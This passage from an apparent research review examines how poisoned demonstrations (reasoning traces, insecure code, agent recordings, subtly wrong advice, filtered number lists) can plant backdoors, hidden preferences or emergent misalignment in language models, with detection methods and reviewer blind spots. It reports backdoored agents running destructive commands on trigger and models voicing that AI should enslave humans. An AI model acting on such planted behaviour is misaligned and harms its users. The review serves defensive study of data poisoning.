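*Thought-Transfer* presents its attack as especially dangerous because the poisoned dataset raised benchmark scores, by 10% to 15% according to the abstract, which would make developers want to use it. However, the paper measures these gains against the same model before any reasoning training, so they don't show that the poison helped.

Clean reasoning data also produces large gains. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), training on ordinary maths traces raised the base version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 65.7% to 83.5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The base version starts from a lower score than the instruction-tuned one in *Thought-Transfer*.

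Foerster and colleagues made the missing comparison by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on s1K with and without their own poison, using LoRA both times. The table shows their scores beside those from the VPN recommendation test. AIME24 is a maths competition with 30 problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, before reasoning training | 20.0 | 39.4 | 78.0 |
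| 14B, trained with 10 poisoned examples | 33.3 | 51.0 | 88.2 |
| 32B, before reasoning training | 26.7 | 49.0 | 84.0 |
| 32B, trained on clean data | 43.3 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| 32B, trained with 210 poisoned examples | 33.3 | 57.6 | 89.8 |

Most of the improvement in the larger model also appears without poison. All nine poisoned models that Foerster and colleagues tested scored lower than the clean one on AIME24 and higher on GPQA. The AIME24 gap in the table is only three problems, and there was only one clean model to compare with, so neither difference is strong evidence of an effect from the poison. *Thought-Transfer* found that benchmark scores changed little as the poisoning rate rose. Its smallest models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, scored lower after training on the reasoning set, so the gain from the reasoning data depends on the model.

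The poison doesn't spoil the gains from good reasoning data, so developers who judge the data by benchmark scores have no reason to reject the poisoned set.

### Traces that change while the answers stay the same

Four months before *Thought-Transfer*, Foerster and colleagues had also poisoned only the traces. They wanted to make the model solve the wrong problem and so give the wrong final answer, but this proved difficult. Four of them later worked on *Thought-Transfer*.

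The main test used four maths problems. In each, the task is to find the last three digits of a product, either of the whole numbers from 1 to $x$ (a factorial) or of the first $x$ Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers. A poisoned trace begins with a few sentences of ordinary work on the problem in the question. Next is a connecting sentence with the false claim that this problem is equivalent to another, and the rest of the trace solves the other one. The question and final answer are unchanged, so the answer is still correct for the original problem.

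The attack splits the poison across training examples so that none contains all of it. Some examples lead from factorials to Fibonacci numbers, others from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, and the rest from Lucas to Mersenne numbers. If the model chains these links, a factorial question could end with a Mersenne calculation. The problem itself is the trigger, however the user words it, so the attack needs no trigger phrase.

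The researchers added between 30 and 210 such examples to s1K and trained the 32-billion-parameter model for ten epochs. They tested it on 400 questions with values of $x$ that did not appear in the added examples.

| Poisoned examples | Traces that ended on another problem (%) | Answers to another problem (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| 60 | 10.25 | 3.25 | 67 |
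| 150 | 58 | 11.75 | 67.5 |
| 210 | 63.75 | 14 | 68 |

A quarter of the questions were about Mersenne numbers, which had no onward link. Without those questions, the highest rate for traces was 85%. The poison clearly affected the written reasoning, but most answers did not reflect it. Longer chains were rare, and the full chain from factorials to Mersenne numbers never appeared in more than 3% of tests. Two sets of coding problems gave similar results. With 210 poisoned examples, 41% and 36% of the traces switched to another problem, but only about 9% and 8% of the answers did.

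The researchers offer two explanations. Sometimes the model's output argues against the false equivalence and returns to the original problem, or just drops the idea. They found such explicit arguments in only 17 of 680 outputs, so these can't account for much of the gap. More often, the model solves the wrong problem in the trace, then starts the answer as if the trace weren't there.

The researchers suspect that this has to do with the special markers at the start of the reasoning and the start of the answer. They think the model learned to connect the reasoning marker with the poisoned logic and the answer marker with normal logic. When an output contained extra markers by mistake, the line of reasoning tended to change at each one. The researchers also added their own marker, a short meaningless string, at the point where each poisoned trace switches problems. Using the same string at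 the start of the answer raised the share of poisoned answers from 14% to 19.25%.

The researchers take the results as a sign that reasoning models have some natural robustness to this kind of poison. The training data may also have taught the model to behave this way, since every poisoned example showed a trace about the wrong problem followed by an answer to the right one, and the model reproduced that pattern. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, and another of their tests supports it. When they also changed the final answers, but only for the last of the three links, 84% of the answers for that link were poisoned. For the two links that still had correct answers in training, the figure stayed at about 14%.

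### Why the two studies disagree

The attack in *Thought-Transfer* affected the final answer, while the one by Foerster and colleagues mostly didn't. The amount of poison can't explain this difference, because Foerster and colleagues used up to 210 examples and ten epochs, compared with ten examples and three epochs in *Thought-Transfer*.

Whether the training data showed the model how to answer the tested kind of question probably matters more. The maths attack tested the model on the same kinds of problem as its poisoned examples, which all gave correct answers, so the poisoned reasoning had to override those demonstrations to succeed. In the textbook attack, the poisoned examples were chemistry problems whose answers named a molecule. Nothing in the training data showed how to answer a request for a textbook, so the model had only the poisoned traces to go on.

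The behaviours also differ in how much they conflict with what the model has learned. A textbook recommendation fits easily into an otherwise good answer, whereas solving a Fibonacci problem in place of a factorial one means giving up a calculation the model can already do. The aromaticity attack falls between these in both conflict and success rate, which was 43%. It was also the attack in which self-correction seemed to help. Success fell by 12% as the researchers raised the limit on the model's reasoning from 512 to 2,048 tokens, though the false idea returned when they allowed 4,096 or more. The success rate for the textbook recommendation stayed at around 80% whatever the limit.

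The studies also differed in model size and training method, so these explanations remain guesses until someone plants both behaviours in the same model. For now, it seems reasonable to expect poisoned traces to work better for adding something to an answer than for reversing it.

A forum post, *Reasoning traces as a path to data efficient generalization*, considers a more ambitious attack, in which the attacker wants a secretly loyal model. It argues that demonstrating the right action for every situation would be difficult, but that traces could teach the model how to think about serving somebody's interests. The model might then apply that thinking to new situations after far fewer examples. The post reports no experiment. The VPN result gives the idea some support, because the model used the planted reasoning on questions it had not seen. The maths results point to a risk for the attacker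 that the model learns to write such reasoning without acting on it. The post also raises this risk, and concedes that traces openly reasoning about a hidden loyalty would be easy to spot.

### Traces that waste computation

An attacker may want to lengthen a model's reasoning without changing its answers. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to write far longer traces whenever the prompt contained the phrase "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations." Each poisoned example put a long, fluent but unnecessary passage before the original trace and kept the correct answer. On MATH-500, the trigger made one model's traces more than 17 times longer. The attack needed a large share of the data, with 10% to 40% of the 500 training examples poisoned. Each result rests on only 15 test questions. Accuracy changed by less than 8 points in the main tests of the two largest models,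 but for some smaller models it fell by more than 80 points on school maths problems. A contributor would have trouble getting such examples accepted, because even a reviewer skimming the trace would notice pages of padding.

### Buying worked solutions from experts

One contributor could easily write ten poisoned solutions. Because the final answers are correct, a reviewer who checks only the result, or a program that compares answers with a key, would approve all ten. The contributor also doesn't need access to the subject they want to influence, as long as they can write the traces.

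Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions written by specialists who also supplied their reasoning, offers some evidence of how thoroughly people review expert work. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* describes a later audit of the chemistry and biology questions by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. Scale AI, a data vendor involved in the exam, put the error rate at 18% after its own check. These are test questions and presumably honest mistakes, so they don't show how often anyone poisons training data. But if reviewers missed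 that many wrong answers, they would probably also miss a misleading sentence in the middle of a correct solution.

Reading the whole trace would help reviewers a lot. A chemist would wonder why a VPN service appears in a solution about reactants, and would know that aromaticity isn't limited to benzene-like molecules. Anyone who looked up *The Organic Chemist* would find that the book doesn't exist. A reference to a real textbook would be harder to object to, since an honest expert might well include one. Reviewers may also be more forgiving of traces written as a chatbot thinking to itself, where an irrelevant aside looks less out of place than in a textbook solution.

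Vendors could also search a whole batch for names of products, books or software packages that appear repeatedly in the traces but never in the questions. This would take much less work than having experts reread every step. It might have caught the textbook and the VPN service, but it would have missed the false rule about aromaticity, which has no distinctive name to search for.

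## Experiments on code demonstrations

Code can be insecure even if it works when the buyer runs it. Both versions of the function below redirect a website's visitor to another page, and should do so only if that page belongs to example.com. They are adapted from a pair that *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses to show how its training data was built.

```python
# Insecure
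def access():
    url = request.args.get("target", "")
    if "example.com" in url:
        return redirect(url)
    return "Invalid URL"

# Secure
def access():
    url = request.args.get("target", "")
    host = urlparse(url).hostname
    if host and host.endswith(".example.com"):
        return redirect(url)
    return "Invalid URL"
```

Suppose the buyer tests each version with a page on a subdomain of example.com and a page on an unrelated site. Both versions accept the first and reject the second. But the insecure version only checks whether the text "example.com" appears in the address. It would also accept a page on a fraudster's site with that text in its file name, so a link that seems to lead to a trusted site could take visitors to a fake login page. A buyer who only checks whether the code runs and passes its tests would accept either version.

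### From visible flaws to disguised ones

In 2021 Schuster and colleagues poisoned the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so that it recommended a weak form of encryption. A scanner, which searches code for known risky patterns without running it, could have found the insecure lines. Aghakhani and colleagues later hid insecure code in comments, which scanners usually skip. Developers can remove this poison by stripping out comments before training. The finished model also writes the flaw as ordinary code, which a scanner can find.

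Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, got around both problems with an attack called CodeBreaker. (This is Shenao Yan, not the Yan who led the virtual prompt experiments.) They had GPT-4 rewrite insecure lines, keeping the flaw, until scanners no longer flagged them. A model trained on the rewritten lines produces code with the flaw hidden in the same way, so scanning its output doesn't catch the flaw either.

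The researchers took 20 real files that displayed web pages safely and kept them as "good" samples. They made a "bad" version of each by adding a trigger at the start of the function and replacing the safe call with an insecure one that could let an attacker's script run in a visitor's browser. Training on both versions teaches the model to write the insecure call only after the trigger. They made seven copies of each bad file to match an earlier attack. Together with the good samples, this gave 160 poisoned files in a set of 80,000, or 0.2%.

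They trained a model with 350 million parameters on this set and had it complete 40 unfinished files ten times each. The table shows how many of the 400 completions were insecure under the version of the attack designed to evade scanners.

| Trigger | With trigger, after one pass | With trigger, after three passes | Without trigger, after one pass | Without trigger, after three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
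| A fixed comment | 178 | 123 | 2 | 0 |
| An unrelated import line | 173 | 153 | 73 | 15 |
| The usual import line for this task | 157 | 113 | 32 | 10 |

The usual import line is the most practical trigger because anyone doing this task might type it. However, the model wrote more insecure code when the import line was absent than when the fixed comment was absent.

The attack used more poisoned data, relative to the relevant clean examples, than the 0.2% poisoning rate suggests. Only 536 of the 432,243 files in the clean pool used the safe call, so a random sample of about 80,000 would contain roughly 100 of them. The 140 bad files therefore probably outnumbered the secure examples of the same task.

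### Coding style as a trigger

Tran and colleagues used the layout of code as a backdoor trigger. Many programming teams run a formatter, a tool that changes line breaks and indentation but not what a program does. In the main experiments, the trigger was the layout produced by Yapf, a formatter for Python. Developers who use Yapf would unknowingly set off the backdoor when they asked the model to finish a function.

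The researchers first tried insecure code from public repositories. Training on it raised the rate of input-validation flaws from 3.4% to 38.2%, but the rate of cross-site scripting flaws only from 0.5% to 2.3%. They then had Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, write about 119,000 short scripts, and used the CodeQL scanner to sort these into secure and insecure ones. Each training example was a script with one function missing, and the answer was that function. Half of the examples paired a script in Yapf style with an insecure answer, and the other half paired a script in no particular style with a secure answer.

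The same Qwen model first learned to recognise five coding styles from 100,258 real scripts, then trained on the poisoned set for one type of weakness. The next table shows the percentage of insecure answers on real scripts relevant to each weakness. For comparison, the last column gives results for a model trained with a fixed trigger phrase, following a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues.

| Weakness | Poisoned examples | Original model | Yapf style | No Yapf style | Fixed trigger |
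|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 9,923 | 3.4 | 90.9 | 5.8 | 90.5 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 9,150 | 3.5 | 64.8 | 5.4 | 51.1 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 12,095 | 0.0 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 46.3 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 16,353 | 0.3 | 95.2 | 9.5 | 95.2 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 6,819 | 4.2 | 35.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The CWE numbers come from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Path traversal lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder, and the two kinds of injection let a user run unauthorized commands on the operating system or a database.

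Tran and colleagues argue that style is a better trigger than a fixed phrase because it runs through the whole script. The results support this for path traversal and both kinds of injection. For the other two weaknesses, the fixed phrase worked about as well. But for input validation, the model trained with the fixed phrase also gave insecure answers 13.2% of the time when the phrase was absent.

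The attack's success also depended on what the script was for. On 1,000 randomly chosen scripts in Yapf style, the rate of input-validation flaws was 46.8%, about half the rate on relevant scripts, but the rate of cross-site scripting flaws was still 83.2%. Most of these scripts presumably have nothing to do with web pages, so the model may have been writing web code where it didn't belong, which a developer would notice.

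The attack also worked on other models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. It made the main model somewhat worse at coding. The original model solved 85.4% of the problems on HumanEval, while the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%.

#### How much of this a data supplier could do

The attacker in this study trains the model and then publishes it, which Fendley and colleagues would class as model poisoning. A supplier couldn't arrange the first round of training, but that round doesn't matter much, since a model trained only on the poisoned set still gave insecure answers to 87.7% of the input-validation prompts in Yapf style.

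Mixing the poison with other data had a much larger effect. When the researchers combined the poisoned set with the 100,258 style examples in a single round, a smaller Qwen model gave insecure answers no more often than before training. The style examples included about 20,000 ordinary completions in Yapf style, which contradicted the poison. Still, the failure of about 9,900 poisoned examples is hard to reconcile with Souly and colleagues' finding that 50 to 90 were enough for a simple backdoor, even among 100,000 clean ones. In most tests, the rates before and after training were identical to the decimal. This is surprising after training on about 120,000 examples, so something may have gone wrong in this experiment.

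The poisoned answers would also be easy to spot, because each opens with a sentence stating that the input is in the trigger style and that the code must therefore be as follows. An attacker who publishes a model can hide this sentence from its users, but a reviewer at a data vendor would see it above every insecure function.

### Demonstrations for coding agents

Developers also train coding agents on demonstrations that record a whole task, including the agent's reasoning, the commands it runs, their results and its edits to files. The planted behaviour can then be a command that runs on the user's computer. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters.

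The experiments started with about 2,400 clean recordings of a larger model solving coding tasks, then added about 600 or 1,200 poisoned recordings, equal to 25% or 50% of the original set. In each poisoned recording, the agent comes across a nonsense keyword in a file or file name and runs a harmful command, such as one that deletes the project. Each poisoned recording also had a clean twin without the keyword or the command, so the poisoned recordings made up about 17% or 25% of the training data.

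On tasks like those in training, the attack succeeded at least 86% of the time with either amount of poison. On five unfamiliar code repositories, it succeeded 33% to 63% of the time with the smaller amount and 84% to 95% with the larger. Testing only familiar tasks would not have shown how much the amount of poison mattered. The agents almost never ran the command when the keyword was absent.

The attack also depended on the reasoning in the poisoned recordings, where the agent states that it has noticed the trigger and will run the command. When the researchers removed these statements, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. Anyone who read one of the effective recordings would therefore see the attack described.

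Another difficulty for a supplier is that the same model can run in different agent programs, which format commands differently. The poisoned recordings came from Claude Code, where the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the smaller model. In Codex, the rate was 37%.

After training, the models scored 5 to 7 points lower on a standard test of fixing real software bugs. This drop wouldn't necessarily reveal the poisoning, since Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on clean data lowered small coding models' scores by about five points. They recovered some of the loss with a short round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for solving them. A supplier couldn't take this step either. They conclude that a reliable backdoor in a modern coding agent requires more than a few poisoned recordings, though they didn't test fewer than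 about 600.

### What tests, scanners and reviewers would catch

Software companies already check code for flaws, and ordinary tests catch some poisoned code. A test may fail when a program imports a library under the wrong name, as in the web-scraping attack, and a stray print statement shows up in the output. But tests miss a security flaw unless someone thinks to try hostile input, such as a misleading address for the function at the start of this section.

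Scanners catch flaws that match a known pattern. CodeQL would flag the insecure functions in *Poison with Style*, because the researchers used it to select them. Another scanner, Meta's CodeShield, caught about 74% of the command-injection flaws that a poisoned model wrote, but none of the flaws in input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting. So a buyer who relies on one scanner can miss whole categories of flaws. Telling the model to write secure code left the rates of insecure answers almost unchanged.

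CodeBreaker's files got past five scanners, and one version also got past GPT-4. Newer language models detect such code much more often. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) made 150 samples of insecure code designed to evade GPT-4, covering 15 weaknesses. When told which weakness to look for, GPT-4 recognised 23% of the samples, GPT-5 mini 98% and GPT-5.4 all of them. Without that hint, GPT-5 mini found 95%. However, every sample was insecure, so a model that labelled all code insecure would have scored 100%. The researchers also produced insecure code that evaded GPT-5, so attackers can adapt to newer models.

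#### Scanning the trained model

The same study, published in March 2026, introduced CodeScan, a method for checking a finished model without seeing its training data. It works because a poisoned model tends to complete the planted code when given its first token, even without the trigger. CodeScan takes 20 unfinished programs, adds one possible token to the end of each and has the model continue. If many of the continuations share a structure, GPT-5 mini checks that structure for the flaw. Otherwise, the scan moves on to the next token.

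Yan, Arora and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. In the main test, it flagged all 84 poisoned models of about 7 billion parameters and correctly recovered the planted code from 81 of them. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models. The average scan took about an hour. These are strong results, and a developer could use the method without knowing which vendor supplied the poison.

CodeScan's main limitation is that the user has to say in advance which weaknesses to look for. It also missed one of three versions of a flaw that the researchers planted in a single model. The missed version rarely appeared even with the trigger, so spreading the poison over several versions also weakened the attack.

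### The scale of the experiments

Most of these experiments used far more poisoned data than one contributor would likely supply, and all of the models are much smaller than the leading coding assistants.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Poisoned examples | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, Wang and colleagues | 350 million | 160, including 20 unaltered | 0.2% |
| Yan, Arora and colleagues | 7–34 billion | about 800–4,000 | 1–5% |
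| Syros and colleagues | 4–9 billion | about 600–1,200 | 17–25% |
| Tran and colleagues | 7–70 billion | 6,819–16,353 | 50% |

Only the CodeBreaker experiment is close to what one contributor could manage, because it used 20 distinct insecure files, but its model was by far the smallest. Yan, Arora and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison on a 7-billion-parameter model, starting at 160 poisoned examples in 80,000. The attack became more successful as they added poison. In some runs, CodeScan found the planted code even though the attack still rarely worked.

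The number of secure examples of the same task may matter as much as the size of the whole dataset. The CodeBreaker files probably outnumbered the secure examples of their task, and a contributor could do the same with a few dozen insecure examples if the task were narrow enough and few others were writing demonstrations for it.

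## Experiments in which demonstrations change behaviour they do not show

The poisoned code in Tran and colleagues' experiments taught models to write insecure code. Training on such code can also change how a model answers questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A model can even pick up another model's preferences from text that never mentions them. In both cases, someone could read every demonstration and still not know how the trained model will behave.

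### Insecure code and answers on other subjects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026; first reported in February 2025), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding demonstrations. Each prompt was an ordinary request for code, and each answer was code with a security flaw and no explanation.

The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o rated the answers for harm and classed about 20% as misaligned, compared with none from the original model. In some answers, the trained model wrote that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

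These rates depend heavily on the questions. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the article, one referee points out that misalignment was lower on 48 further questions that the researchers had chosen in advance.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but it didn't show the same broad misalignment. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

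The teaching control is the most informative because it changed only the prompts and kept the same answers. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalises from the intent the answers imply, since somebody who slips flaws into code without being asked seems malicious. The referee offered a simpler explanation, that an innocent prompt overrides whatever the model would otherwise have generalised. On either account, a contributor who writes only the prompts can affect how much harm a flawed answer does.

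### Wrong advice in eight fields

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, tested whether the effect was specific to code. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones had more technical detail.

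The researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 questions. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. For example, a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage on average than obviously wrong advice. The gap may come partly from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. Still, an attacker can make the errors harder to spot without weakening the attack. In Wan and colleagues' James Bond experiments, by contrast, examples that could pass a label check had a much weaker effect.

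Chua and colleagues also found the effect with subtly harmful professional advice, in a study that Betley and colleagues cite in their reply to the referees. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on the medical set, 40% after the legal set and 51% after the security set. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, the rates were 18%, 5% and 14%.

Automatic screening may not catch such data. OpenAI's checks on fine-tuning data did not flag Betley and colleagues' datasets as malicious. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data which passed a safety screen could still misalign a small model.

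### Persona features inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for a reason why bad car advice should lead to talk of robbing banks. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal state into simpler parts called features. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the state at one token, the tool approximates it as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

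where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is a fixed direction for feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how active that feature is. Most of the $a_i$ are zero at any moment, and researchers can often guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

The tool had 2.1 million features. The researchers selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers. They then tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of $d_i$ to the model's state as it writes. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly.

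The most powerful of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

The researchers' explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Some of these characters would give bad advice, so making the model more like them lowers the loss on all the wrong answers at once. But these characters also behave badly in other ways, and the model picks up those habits too.

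Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) caution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that talk of personas may describe correlations more than it explains the mechanism. The steering results are stronger evidence than a correlation, since changing the feature changed the behaviour, but they don't prove that fine-tuning works only through these features.

### How much of the data has to be wrong

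In all the experiments above, every answer in the training set was bad. Wang and colleagues also mixed wrong answers with correct ones, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500 examples) were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only at 75% (4,500 examples) and was mild. One contributor's 50 demonstrations out of 10,000 would be 0.5%, far below either level.

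One referee of the Nature article objected that Betley and colleagues had not tested the realistic case, in which only a small fraction of the examples in a developer's data are unsafe. Betley's team agreed that emergent misalignment is unlikely in most realistic settings where people choose their data carefully. They defended the work mainly as evidence of how little researchers understand about generalisation.

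A share of bad answers below 25% isn't necessarily safe, though. Wang and colleagues note that other kinds of poisoning work at much lower rates. In their own mixtures, the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad answers, although the model still passed every misalignment test. The share needed may be much smaller if the misalignment only has to appear in a certain context. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when a trigger was present. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, 200 pieces of risky financial advice were enough to cause misalignment under a system prompt that asked for malicious behaviour.

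Because the total was always 6,000, the mixtures can't show whether the number of bad answers or their share mattered. The mixtures also came from a single field, whereas a real instruction-tuning set would include correct demonstrations from many others. Wang and colleagues found that a short round of later training on correct examples, even from another field, mostly reversed the misalignment, so including such examples from the start would probably reduce it too.

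#### Data that people wrote

Nearly all of this research uses answers written by language models, but developers pay contributors to write answers themselves. With human-written data, Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment only when the trained model had also become slightly incoherent or when the original model was already slightly misaligned.

Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the most upvoted answer to each question from a chemistry forum and another on the most downvoted answer. Both became broadly misaligned, and the downvoted answers had the larger effect. Since the upvoted answers also caused misalignment, part of the effect presumably comes from fine-tuning on forum text weakening the model's earlier safety training. The additional misalignment from the downvoted answers is better evidence that bad human-written answers can misalign a model, but nobody has published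 the same test with paid expert demonstrations.

#### Training and test conditions

Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually grew as the loss on the bad data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules, and none produced a model that learned the bad data equally well but stayed much better aligned. A developer probably can't prevent this misalignment by adjusting training settings while still fitting the data closely.

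Models trained on harmful demonstrations can show more misalignment when test questions resemble the training data. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue number sequences under a system prompt telling it to be evil, and it often produced numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on 14,927 of these answers was most misaligned when the test questions were worded like the training prompts. Models trained on insecure code gave more harmful answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code, and some showed misalignment only in this format. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary chat questions could therefore miss damage from code demonstrations.

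### Preferences that pass through numbers

The "evil" numbers look suspicious, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, works with numbers that have no visible link to the trait. The teacher model gets a system prompt such as "You love owls" and continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student often starts naming owls as its favourite animal.

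Cloud and colleagues concluded that, with number sequences, this requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theory behind this condition, and a simplified version of it is short. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small change $\delta$ to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. On the number prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

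$$\Delta = \eta J^\top J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step can't point away from the teacher's own change, whatever the prompts are about. The argument fails if the models start with different weights, because most of the difference between their outputs is then unrelated to $\delta$. It also doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, where a system prompt produces the trait and the teacher's weights stay the same. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation (2026)* offers an explanation for that case, treating the prompt as if it added a fixed vector to the teacher's internal state, and finds that the student learns a similar vector.

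Abilities can pass between models this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher that counted letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. When a student with the same base model was trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points. A student from another model family, Nemotron, didn't improve.

Tang and colleagues show that a student can pick up the teacher's preference without sharing its base, but that a shared base makes a very large difference. Using very small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, they counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. This happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35.3 points in the probability of naming the animal. When the two had different starting weights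 and had read their pretraining data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though a few of these runs had much larger gains.

An outside attacker may not have access to the buyer's base model. Contributors who draft answers with the buyer's own chatbot could accidentally supply data from a matching model, if the buyer trains its next model from the same base. Someone would still have to give that chatbot a hidden instruction, and the attack needs a lot of data. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), experiments that show the effect usually use tens of thousands of examples.

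### Why the effect appears in some runs and fails in others

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and its rank setting limits how many directions each part of the model can change in. They found the strongest transfer at middle ranks and none when they trained all the weights. Changing the system prompt could also remove the effect. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt.

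Five months later, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputed the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, and low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student trained at rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, while one with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

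Repeating a small dataset did not work as well as adding new examples. Feng and colleagues think a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise each list separately, but that with more lists or tighter limits on the weights, it becomes easier to learn the teacher's preference, the one simple change that explains all the lists. These rates are closer to upper limits than to typical results, because the researchers report each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer.

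Researchers have proposed penalties that hold a model close to its original state as a defence against emergent misalignment, but in Feng and colleagues' tests, penalties of this general kind made hidden preferences transfer more strongly. Whether a dataset is dangerous therefore depends partly on how the buyer trains on it, which a vendor checking the data can't know.

### Ordinary answers that carry a preference

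*Phantom Transfer* used ordinary short answers rather than number lists, which developers do not buy from experts. A teacher model told to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, wrote the answers, and the preference passed between models from different companies. About 100 search patterns per target removed obvious references, then a language model checked each remaining answer three times and discarded any that seemed at all favourable to the target. One of the answers left after filtering explains an API as "A software intermediary."

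Some traces of the preference passed these filters. The pro-British set still included a party checklist with "bin liners" on it and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love", though a later and better-informed filter removed both. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which language models and people could often identify the preference by reading the data. In the original work, however, a model told about the attack caught less than 6% of the poisoned answers. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the traces show up mainly as a pattern across many answers.

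Subtle cues in the wording would explain why the teacher and student need not share a base model, since all large models learn similar associations from similar text. If the attack does rely on such cues, it is closer to a very faint version of Yan and colleagues' slanted answers than to the number experiments. But removing the most obvious cues does not stop it. Rewriting every answer only weakened the attack, and even a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped only one of four attacks.

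The researchers also made the preference conditional. They had Gemma 3 reword the prompts under a pro-Reagan instruction and, in a separate step, write the answers under a pro-Catholic one. Models trained on a mix of 25,000 of these pairs and 25,000 clean ones named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. Asking a model about its favourite things had detected the unconditional attack every time, with false alarms in 30% of tests on a clean model, but it worked much less well on the conditional attack.

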